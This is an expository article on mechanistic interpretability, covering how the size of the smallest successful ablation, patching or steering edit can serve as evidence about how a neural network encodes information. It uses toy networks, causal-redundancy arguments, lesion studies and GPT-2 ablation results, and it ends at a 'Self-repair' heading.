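# Using intervention difficulty as evidence about how a neural network encodes a representation

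## What it means to measure the difficulty of an intervention

A neural network computes its output through a long series of intermediate numbers, which a researcher with access to the network can overwrite while it runs. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by their internal workings, relies on this. If a language model produces the wrong pronoun after someone overwrites part of its internal activity, that part was probably involved in selecting the pronoun. Researchers can also measure how much they had to overwrite to change the behavior. Some behaviors change after an edit to a few numbers and others only after edits across most of the network, and this difference may be evidence about how the network stores the information behind each behavior.

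The difficulty of an intervention is the size of the smallest change, within a stated family of changes, that produces a stated change in behavior. The difficulty of removal is this size when the goal is to make a behavior disappear, and the difficulty of production is this size when the goal is to make it appear where it was absent. The family must be stated because different families count different things, so a change to three attention heads can't be directly compared with a change to three directions. Readers also need to know what the parts of a network are to interpret either number.

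### A sentence inside a transformer

A competent language model continues "Jane walked because" with "she" and "John walked because" with "he". The pair comes from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a set of 29 linguistic tasks for comparing interpretability methods. To get the pronoun right, the model has to carry information about the name forward to the last word.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each token position. These numbers are activations. They change with every input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron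 (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the update at layer ℓ, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream just after the attention step. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the initial vector for the token and everything that heads and MLPs have added since. At "because", the stream begins with no trace of Jane. Some attention head has to bring it there before the model converts the vector at that position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. *Observable Propagation* (2023) takes the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" as the measure of the model's preference, which gives an intervention a single number to move.

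*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of such a vector. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, using the same weights for every input. Each neuron is itself a direction (weight 1 on that neuron, 0 on the rest), but most directions mix many neurons. Suppose the stream has 768 coordinates and gender lies along the direction that weights them all equally, at 1/√768, or about 0.036. Gender then takes up one dimension but involves every neuron. Moving the activation one unit along that direction shifts each neuron by only 0.036, so a researcher who inspected neurons one at a time might not notice the change.

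Whether such information counts as "localized" depends on the basis, or choice of axes. A suitable rotation of the axes turns the 768-neuron direction into a single coordinate. Barez and colleagues explain that such a rotation leaves the computation in the residual stream unchanged, because no operation there singles out individual coordinates. In an MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so the hidden units' axes are meaningful in themselves, and the claim that one neuron holds the information is stronger for an MLP than for the residual stream.

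### Four questions about encoding

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. Its encoding is the form in which it carries that information. The statement "the model encodes gender" leaves this form unspecified, and one could want to know at least four things about it.

One measure of an intervention's difficulty is how many parts of the network carry the information it targets. In a distributed code, many parts each carry a portion. The number depends on what counts as a part and on how one tests the remaining parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces a model's prediction of "her" after "The princess lost" to a graph of 150 pieces of the network's weights. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping the graph's pieces and masking the others raises the probability to 1.000,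 but an adversarially chosen masking lowers it to 0.443, so the 150 pieces do not quite capture everything that matters to the prediction.

A code can also be redundant, meaning that several parts each carry enough of the information on their own. If three attention heads each bring Jane's gender to the token "because", disabling one may change nothing, even though that head alone would have been enough.

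Distributed and redundant codes are easy to confuse. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch version of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, and then trained linear classifiers to tell grammatically male from female words using the model's 768-number vectors. The classifier scored above 92% with all the neurons, above 77% with only the best neuron, and still above 92% with every neuron except that one. So no neuron they tested holds all the information, and the classifier doesn't need the best one. These results are consistent with a distributed code, in which hundreds of neurons each hold a small portion of the information, and with a redundant code, in which several groups of neurons each hold nearly all of it. Telling the two apart would require testing whether small, non-overlapping groups of neurons are sufficient by themselves.

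Difficulty can also be measured by the number of dimensions involved. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) derives one gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" by finding the axis along which the members of the pairs differ most, though two axes seemed to capture gender better in Mistral-7B. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) uses 100 gender directions for each of three languages. It finds them by training a classifier, deleting the direction the classifier relies on, and repeating the process on what remains. The studies used different models, but much of the gap between 1 and 100 comes from their methods, because the first stops at the dominant axis while the second continues to weaker ones.

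The last aspect is the shape of the encoding. If the encoding is linear, the activation's position along a fixed direction varies with the information. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts this way, but there are known exceptions. Mueller and colleagues cite features that a network encodes in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction.

### Five kinds of intervention

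Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with an average, or with its value on an unrelated input. If ablating an attention head makes the model assign equal probability to "she" and "he", the head contributed to the choice between them.

Linear erasure edits activations so that no linear classifier can recover a given label from them. The basic step removes the part of an activation h that lies along a direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Researchers often have to repeat this step, since a new classifier may still recover the label from another direction.

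Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a researcher saves the residual stream at some layer and position while the model runs on "John walked because", inserts it into the run on "Jane walked because", and checks whether the output changes to "he". A narrower patch replaces only the component along a unit vector a, by changing the Jane activation h_J to h_J + (a·h_M − a·h_J)a, where h_M is the John activation.

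In steering, the researcher adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations, h′ = h + αv, and raises α until the behavior changes. The intervention itself doesn't need activations from a second run.

In causal abstraction, a researcher guesses the algorithm a network uses, for instance "store the gender of the name, then output the matching pronoun". The researcher then looks for an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, under which interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. To test a map, the researcher swaps one variable for its value on another input, maps the result back into activations and lets the network finish running. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same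 swap.

### Information present and information used

Two further tools read a network without changing it. A probe, like the ones Klein and colleagues used, is a classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. It needs no labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to.

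A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something else. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that detects the identity of each word and gets the category right as a result. A network can also fail to use information it contains. In one condition of the experiments in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 74% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly.

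In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, a task for which nesting depth seems useful. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

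Sharma and colleagues' erasure result supports only the conclusion that the network can do without the depth and distance directions at the place where they were removed. It does not show that the network does not use depth, since, as Barez and colleagues warn, another copy of the information or another pathway may take over after erasure. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention mechanism, they found that these directions do help determine where attention goes.

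The reverse mismatch also occurs in vision transformers that count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that patching some middle-layer activations flips the predicted count, although probes recover little about the count from them. The mismatch persists when sparse autoencoders split activations into dictionary features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds only a weak overlap between the features a probe weights most and those to which the model's behavior is sensitive.

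### The units of cost

Only an intervention can measure how difficult it is to change a behavior, and there are several ways to express that difficulty. The most obvious is the number of neurons, heads or layers the intervention has to change. These counts trade off against one another. On average over the 12 tasks in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), sets of 64 or more neurons could work from within a single layer, while smaller sets did substantially better when the neurons came from several layers.

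Difficulty can also be measured by the number of directions an intervention changes, but interventions that change the same number can have very different effects, as the Jane and John task shows. In a model with 31 million parameters, Arora and colleagues swapped the value along a single direction and measured how far the model's odds moved toward the other pronoun, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. A direction trained to make the swap succeed scored 2.50, a probe's direction 1.74, the difference between the two average activations 0.52, and a random direction 0.03. Replacing the entire vector scored 2.04, less than the trained direction alone. Perhaps the rest of the vector offsets part of the effect, or perhaps training found a direction that the network does not ordinarily use. The same training method can also make a model produce arbitrary outputs, which gives some support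 to the second explanation.

A third way to measure difficulty is to count the token positions an intervention must change. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies models that infer a task from worked examples in the prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at any single position never transferred the task to another prompt. Transfer required changing the activations at nearly all the positions.

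The natural measure of steering difficulty is the length of the added vector. The strength α is a poor substitute, because the same α can produce a small change in one layer and a large change in another. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore reports the relative change, ρ = ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖. The minimum intervention needed also varies from prompt to prompt. *RAPTOR* (2026) searches for the least strength needed at each layer and finds a median in the single digits or low tens, with a long tail of cases that need far more, so an average would describe few cases well.

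In causal abstraction, the difficulty of an intervention is the complexity of the alignment map. This map can range from a simple rotation of the axes to a many-layered network that transforms the space nonlinearly before picking out any variables.

Difficulty can also mean search effort, which is the researcher's work rather than the size of the edit. Testing N components one at a time takes on the order of N runs of the model, as Mueller and colleagues point out, and testing every combination takes on the order of 2^N. That is about a million runs for 20 components, and it is infeasible for 100. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as adding the most promising component at each step, which may miss the smallest set that works. Most published edit sizes are therefore upper limits, because a smaller edit may exist.

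These units need not agree. Flipping the equal-weight gender direction described earlier means changing one direction or 768 neurons, and the vector that flips it may be short. A count in one unit also can't be interpreted without knowing the others. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports patching experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, which had to choose an agent's next action on the way to a goal. Patching a single layer changed the action in 0 of 456 runs, and patching all layers together always changed it. All the information a transformer has about its input must pass through each layer in turn, so replacing one layer's residual stream at every position with its state from a second input must produce the same next token as the second input would. The one-layer patches therefore probably failed because they replaced only some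 of the positions or part of the stream, not because no single layer holds the information. The number of layers needed depends on how much of each layer the patch covers.

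## When a cheap or costly intervention supports a claim about encoding

The size of the smallest successful edit depends on the network, on the edits a researcher allows and on what counts as success, whereas a claim about encoding concerns the network alone. An argument from the size of an edit to an encoding therefore has to fix the other choices first. Let F be a family of interventions, let c(i) be the size of intervention i, and let E(i) be its effect on the behavior. For a required effect t, the intervention cost is

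C(F, c, t) = min { c(i) : i ∈ F and E(i) ≥ t }.

If nothing in F reaches t, the cost is infinite. The cost to remove a behavior, where t is its loss, and the cost to produce it, where t is its appearance, are exact versions of the difficulty of removal and of production.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a vocabulary for stating F. They sort interventions by how they change a variable's mechanism, the function that computes it. A hard intervention fixes the variable at a constant, as when someone sets an attention head's output to zero. A soft intervention substitutes a different function. An interventional, the most general type, turns the old function into a new one, so the new value can depend on what the network would have computed. Steering and the erasure of a direction are interventionals, because they change one component of an activation and keep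 the rest. Fixing neurons at constants can't change one direction alone when several directions share those neurons. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value, such as zeros, noise or values from other inputs, will also change which components appear influential.

E(i) is usually the indirect effect, which is the value of a metric, such as the difference between two logits, on the normal run minus its value after the intervention. t also includes the inputs on which the effect must hold. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for small sets of neurons that reproduce the outputs of a handwritten-digit classifier when every other neuron is set to zero. When they checked the match only on sampled inputs, the sets averaged 12.6 neurons, and 19% of them still matched the classifier throughout a small neighborhood of those inputs.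 When they required a proof covering the whole neighborhood, the sets averaged 15.8 neurons. More generally, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) observes that the circuit a search returns (the subnetwork held responsible for a behavior) varies with how one divides the network into parts, selects connections and measures the match.

### Four toy networks

Even when all of this is fixed, inferring encoding from intervention difficulty can fail, and four very small networks are enough to show how. Each has one or more carriers, which are active when the relevant information is present and zero otherwise. A readout combines the carriers, and the behavior occurs when the readout reaches a threshold. To remove the behavior, a researcher starts with every carrier active and sets some to zero. To produce it, the researcher starts with every carrier at zero and sets some to their active values.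 The difficulty of an intervention is the number of carriers changed.

| Network | Active carriers | Readout | Threshold | Cost to remove | Cost to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one, of value 2 | its value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | four, of value 2 each | maximum | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | four, of value 0.5 each | sum | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | four, of value 0.5 each | sum | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In C, for example, the readout starts at 2. Ablating two carriers lowers it to 1, which still meets the threshold, so a third must be ablated to remove the behavior. If the readout starts at zero, two carriers are enough to raise it to 1 and produce the behavior.

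Networks A and D both fail after one ablation. In A the ablation destroys the only component that carries the signal, while in D it destroys one of four components that each carry a quarter of the signal, and the network needs all four. A researcher who only counted the ablations needed to cause failure would get the same number for both networks, even though the code is in one place in A and spread over four in D.

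C and D differ only in their threshold. Their carriers take the same values on the same inputs, so they encode the information identically. But C has a difficulty of 3 to break and 2 to switch on, while D has 1 and 4. This difference comes entirely from the part of the network that reads the code. A better search wouldn't remove it, because every difficulty in the table is already an exact minimum.

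Measuring the difficulty of both producing and removing the behavior does help. Suppose a network has n interchangeable carriers and needs k of them for the behavior. Producing the behavior requires intervening on k carriers, and removing it requires intervening on n − k + 1, because the behavior stops once fewer than k carriers remain. The two counts add up to n + 1. For B, C and D the sum is 5, so each has four carriers, and for A it is 2, so A has one. Either count alone would fit networks with very different numbers of carriers.

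The calculation assumes that the carriers are interchangeable, which nobody knows in advance about a real network. Even knowing how many carriers must be turned off to stop the behavior and how many must be turned on to start it doesn't determine what each carrier holds. Suppose a fifth network sums four carriers of 0.5 and has a threshold of 0.5. As in B, all four carriers must be turned off to stop the behavior, and only one must be turned on to start it. But each carrier in B holds a full copy, while each carrier in the fifth network holds a quarter of the total. Measuring the readout with one active carrier distinguishes the two networks, because it is 2 in B and 0.5 in the summing network. The researcher can also distinguish them by setting one carrier to −1.1, which lowers the sum to 0.4 and stops the behavior in the summing network, whereas in B the other three carriers keep the maximum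 at 2. However, the carrier never takes the value −1.1 in normal operation, and a network's response to such values may reveal little about how it normally works.

The family of interventions also has to exclude those on the readout, because setting the readout to zero removes the behavior at a cost of 1 in all of these networks. The readout is labeled in a toy network, but a language model's components aren't labeled as holding information or reading it. If ablating a single attention head destroys a behavior, that head may be the only carrier of some information, or the only reader of information that many other components hold.

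### What a search can establish

The table gives the exact size of the smallest successful edit because the networks are small enough to check by hand. In a larger network, a successful edit usually gives only an upper limit on that size. The exception is a successful edit to a single component when size is the number of components edited, since no edit can be smaller.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding the smallest set of neurons in a multilayer perceptron whose ablation changes the output on a given input is NP-hard. The corresponding problems for clamping neurons to a chosen value and for patching are also NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every case of these problems in time polynomial in the size of the network. The optimization problems are also hard to approximate in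 all five of the senses Adolfi and colleagues considered. These are worst-case results, and a trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental record is evidence against this.

A researcher with a short list of suspect heads can feasibly test every combination of them. If no subset of up to k heads changes the output, then for interventions confined to that list, removal requires intervening on more than k heads. This is a lower bound, which an ordinary search doesn't provide.

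Most searches delete one component at a time and stop when any further deletion would make the output wrong. Hadad and colleagues use a small logical network to show how this can overestimate the minimum size. Six nodes take two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the network combines the nodes with exclusive-or, under which two identical signals cancel. The output always equals x₂. Node v₁ computes x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁. The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} gives the right output, but removing any one node makes it wrong, so a one-at-a-time search may stop there and report a size of 3. Removing v₂ and v₃ together keeps the output correct, so the true minimum is v₁ alone.

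The search went wrong because adding a node to a working set can stop it from working. Hadad and colleagues call a success criterion monotonic if adding nodes never does this. They prove that under a monotonic criterion, deleting nodes one at a time ends in a working set that contains no smaller one. A smaller working set may still exist elsewhere in the network.

Monotonicity also links the number of components needed to produce a behavior to the number that must be ablated to stop it. A set of components is blocking if ablating it stops the behavior. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set sharing at least one member with every blocking set is the smallest set sufficient for the behavior. In network C, any three carriers are blocking, and two carriers are enough to overlap with every such trio, which matches the two carriers needed to produce the behavior. In D, each carrier blocks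 by itself, so all four are needed. In B, the only blocking set is the whole group, so any one carrier is enough. If a researcher knows only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues tried this on small vision networks, using blocking sets of at most three components, and in some runs the size of the circuit they had found equaled the lower bound.

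Without such a bound, a failed search is much harder to interpret than a successful one. If a researcher tries many edits to single directions and none changes the behavior, the network may encode the information along several directions, or the search may have missed a suitable single direction. An edit may also have removed the information at its target while later components compensated, an effect called self-repair that ablation studies have measured. A successful edit puts an upper limit on how large an edit is needed, but it leaves open whether the network normally uses the route that the edit exploited.

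### Success and failure as evidence

Neither result proves anything about encoding by itself, but each can favor one encoding over another. How strongly it does so depends on how probable the result would be under each encoding. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit to one direction works with probability 0.8 if the network encodes the information along one direction, and 0.3 if the code is distributed over many directions. The edit can fail in the one-direction case because the researcher estimated the direction badly or because the network compensated. It can succeed in the distributed case because losing a small part of the signal may be enough, as in network D.

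A success then favors the one-direction code by 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. A failure has probability 0.2 under the one-direction code and 0.7 under the distributed code, so it favors the distributed code by 3.5 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should give the one-direction code a probability of about 73% after a success and 22% after a failure. Someone who started at 20% would reach only 40% after a success.

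With these numbers, failure is stronger evidence than success. A failure can have many explanations, but the numbers assume a competent search. The table below changes that assumption, and then the flexibility of the edit.

| Assumption | Chance of success, one direction | Chance of success, distributed | Success favors one direction by | Failure favors distributed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
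| Search misses half of the edits that would work | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Edit flexible enough to work almost regardless of encoding | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |

A poor search halves the chance of success under both encodings, so the ratio of the two chances stays the same and a success is just as strong as evidence. A failure becomes much weaker evidence. Compensation by the network has the same effect if it hides working edits equally often under both encodings. When an edit is so flexible that training can find a direction that flips the output of almost any network, finding one is hardly evidence of anything, but failing to find one would be informative.

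To make the argument properly, a researcher would have to know how likely the method is to succeed on a distributed code. Researchers can't read that probability off the network under study, and most experiments don't estimate it. Repeating the experiment doesn't remove the need for this estimate. The evidence from two successes would combine to about 7 to 1 if they were independent given the encoding, but successes on two prompts that share one trained direction are not independent, because whatever made the direction work on one prompt probably made it work on the other.

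### Redundant causes

Philosophers encountered the problem of network B long before interpretability research. According to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis made precise in 1973, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. An ablation tests whether E would still occur without C. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted this theory along with its best-known difficulties.

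Ablation can miss a cause when the effect is overdetermined. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit at once, and either would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so neither counts as a cause under a test that removes one throw at a time. Mueller describes two neurons that would behave the same way. Each can push a third neuron close to the top of its range, where further input makes little difference, so ablating either one has almost no effect and a search over single neurons discards both. If some kinds of information are more often redundant than others, such a search will be biased against those kinds.

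In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller's language-model examples are backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Mueller says that ablating one head at a time will find the main head and miss its backup. That seems right only if the backup is imperfect, so that the output falls when the main head is ablated. If the backup is perfect, ablating either head alone doesn't change the output.

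Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that components' contributions usually add up, so that each has some measurable effect of its own. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections in language-model circuits into OR gates, where any one input is enough, AND gates, where all inputs are needed, and ADDER gates, where each input contributes its share. OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates joined paths for different functions that the task required. This supports the view that redundancy is common, though a backup path may be an example of preemption rather than overdetermination.

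Mueller recommends testing in two directions, as do Chen and colleagues. Noising puts activations from an altered input into a normal run to test what happens when the normal activations are removed. Denoising puts normal activations into a run on the altered input to test whether they can produce the normal behavior. Chen and colleagues show that noising fully recovers AND gates but not OR gates, and that denoising does the opposite. Network D is an AND gate and network B is an OR gate. If a search noises B's carriers one at a time, and leaves each one noised when that does no harm, it will discard three copies and keep the fourth, so its result will look exactly like network A.

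In Network C, noising or denoising a single carrier doesn't change whether the behavior occurs. Both tests therefore miss all four carriers if the researcher records only the behavior. If the researcher records the value of the readout, every carrier shows an effect of 0.5 in both tests, as in an ADDER gate. So Mueller's point about added contributions holds for graded measurements, but it can fail if the researcher reduces them to a yes or no, or discards effects below a cutoff.

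Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns the philosophical problem into a count that closely resembles the number of changes an intervention needs. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. At 6–5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1. In the toy networks, each carrier has a responsibility of 1 in A and D, 1/3 in C and 1/4 in B, the reciprocals of the number of changes needed for removal. The match depends on the carriers being interchangeable. In a less regular network, a component's responsibility depends on the smallest set of changes in which that component matters, but a smaller set may achieve removal without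 involving it.

The definition also distinguishes cases that have the same removal count. When Suzy's rock arrives first, Chockler and Halpern give her a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, because his rock never hit anything. Preventing the breakage takes two changes whether her rock arrives first or both rocks hit at once. Likewise, a removal count of 2 could mean two active copies, or one active copy and one component on standby. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look at what the second component does in the unedited run.

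### Lesions and the brain

Neuropsychologists have argued for more than a century about what you can infer from breaking part of a system. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked different disorders of language to damage in different places. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts how, in the twentieth century, the patient H.M. lost the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and nearby tissue, which led researchers to conclude that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them.

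A good argument for this method is that interventions can test whether activity matters. Brain imaging only shows which regions are active during a task, much as a probe only shows which activations carry a label. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* calls this weakness of imaging a causality gap and recommends lesions to close it. It adds that if damaging X impairs a process, that damage is sufficient for the impairment, but other damage may cause it too.

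A double dissociation is a better design than a single lesion. *Methods matter* defines it as a pair of results in which damage to one area impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another area impairs B and spares A. This answers the objection that the lesion made everything worse and A was just more fragile. In a language model, ablating some heads would impair pronoun use and spare verb agreement, while ablating others would do the reverse. This control tests whether two functions are separable, not how the network encodes either of them. Two behaviors that each run on their own copy of network D would show a perfect double dissociation, even though each depends on four carriers.

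Karl Lashley doubted that functions have narrow locations. After removing varying amounts of cortex from rats, he proposed the principle of mass action, which holds that impairment depends more on how much tissue is removed than on which tissue. A readout that sums interchangeable carriers would behave the same way. According to *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023), Lashley also observed that deficits are often reversible, sometimes by a further lesion. The biologist Paul Grobstein later concluded that lesions can show that a circuit is adequate for a behavior but never that it is necessary.

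Seghier and Price think this goes too far. They accept it where a patient recovers over time, where the context changes the effect, or where different sets of regions can sustain the same ability (degeneracy). But they think one can sometimes infer necessity where the link between damage and symptom is stable over time and across people. For most purposes they prefer the weaker claim that a lesion L raises the probability of a symptom S, or p(S|L) > p(S|not L). As in the likelihood argument, the lesion is then evidence but not proof.

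Several other worries about inferring function from stroke damage don't carry over to artificial networks. Strokes follow blood vessels, so damage to a critical region tends to come with damage to its neighbors. Brains also differ between people, and scans outline the damage inexactly. A researcher who ablates part of a network chooses exactly what to remove, can restore it afterwards, and can rerun the same network on the same input as often as necessary. The researcher can also test whether an intervention produces a behavior, which is never possible with a stroke.

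Single lesions are still unreliable despite these advantages. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game *Space Invaders* and lesioned every neuron and connection, singly and then in many combinations. The network's average score was 337, against 148 for random play. The most damaging single lesion was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself, yet removing neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections, including that one, had almost no effect. The network could not learn or reorganize during the tests, so recovery can't explain the result. Without its self-connection, neuron 0 may have sent wrong signals that did more harm than sending none.

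When Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged each neuron's contribution over many combinations of lesions, neuron 0 came out as the most important. They conclude that testing each element on its own is not enough, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had found with a microprocessor, and they extend the criticism to double dissociations, which also rely on one lesion at a time. Their result also complicates measurements of intervention difficulty, because a larger edit had less effect than a smaller one it contained, which violates monotonicity. The failure of a large ablation therefore does not show that every smaller ablation inside it would fail too.

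## Ablation: how many components must be removed

The most direct measure of how hard it is to remove a behavior is the number of components that must be disabled before it stops. That number depends on what replaces each disabled component's output and on how the rest of the network responds. Much of the evidence on both factors comes from one small task.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes one kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it answers "Mary". The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to output the name that isn't the subject of the second clause. They scored the model by a margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences the margin averaged 3.56, and the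 right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### What takes the component's place

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zero, which is the simplest replacement but an arbitrary one. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing it can make them malfunction even if they don't use the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and switched to mean ablation, which keeps the average output and removes only the variation around it.

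In mean ablation, the replacement value depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over IOI sentences preserves whatever they all share, such as the fact that one name occurs twice, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Other methods take the replacement from a single different input. Resample ablation uses a random input, while counterfactual ablation uses one that differs from the original only in the information under study, such as the same sentence with different names.

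Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that a replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of what the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, which may make the network process the sentence as if it were a different one, or may clash with what other components carry in a combination that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson fix component A at the constant

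a* = argmin_a E_x [ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ],

where M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M_A(x, a) is the output with A held at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. They find a* by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. They call this optimal ablation.

Replacing a component's value with a*, the constant that minimizes expected loss, raises the loss by no more than any other method whose replacement value doesn't depend on the input x. Any value such a method might draw gives an expected loss at least as high as a* does, so the average over its draws is at least as high. Li and Janson found a wide gap between a* and the other methods in practice when they ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on IOI.

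| Replacement | Loss increase under optimal ablation, as a share of the increase under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as losing the component's information requires. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation is spoofing, because replacing the component with a different constant does less damage. Some of the damage from optimal ablation may also be spoofing, because every possible value of a component might convey something to later layers.

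Suppose a behavior counts as removed once the loss has risen by some amount t. If ablating a set of components at their jointly best constants raises the loss by t, then zero, mean or resample ablation of the same set raises it by at least t. The smallest set whose ablation removes the behavior is therefore at least as large under optimal ablation as under the other methods. The smallest set that must be kept to preserve the behavior is at most as large. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 edges, or connections between components, and ablated all the other edges. The best circuits had 62% lower loss with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

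The guarantee for sets holds only if one chooses the constants together. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, computes one constant vector per component in advance, using up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and reuses these vectors in circuit searches. This takes much less compute than optimizing the constants for each set, but constants that do the least harm one at a time may work badly together when many components are replaced at once.

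### Behaviors that a few parts control

Some early searches found very small sets of units. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates the same hidden units (1,300 here) at each word. They trained a mask to select which units to overwrite, along with the values to write, and penalized the number of units selected. Overwriting 5 units when the network read the subject of a sentence switched the network's preferred verb between singular and plural in 88.8% of cases. Changing the pronoun that followed a profession such as "economist" took 5.7 units on average and worked in 95.8% of cases. When they repeated the edit at every word, 3.3 units were enough for near-perfect success on both tasks, though this changes more activations in total.

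These counts also depend on the value that replaces each component's activation. Li and Janson choose the value that does the least harm, whereas De Cao and colleagues choose the value most likely to produce the opposite output. De Cao and colleagues' result shows that five units can impose a new grammatical number on the network, which is closer to measuring how hard the number is to produce than how hard it is to remove. It doesn't show that the network stores the number in those units. After the edit at the subject, the units' later activations stayed close to normal, but the verb still changed. De Cao and colleagues suspect that these units only set the number and that the network stores it elsewhere.

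*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) counts ablated edges rather than whole components. Ablating an edge changes what one component receives from one earlier component, while other later components still receive the original output. GPT-2 small has 11,611 such edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output. A learned mask that zeroed 12 of them reduced the average toxicity score from 0.944 to 0.567 on prompts that had led to highly toxic continuations, and barely changed the loss on ordinary web text. With mean ablation, the learned mask removed 84 edges.

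The direction of the sevenfold difference is what one would expect if means do less collateral damage than zeros. But the 84-edge mask also lowered toxicity further, to 0.441, and Li and colleagues trained it with a slightly different setting, so the two counts are not for the same effect. Neither mask eliminated toxic text, and twelve edges is only an upper limit on how many must be removed to achieve the smaller reduction.

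### Self-repair

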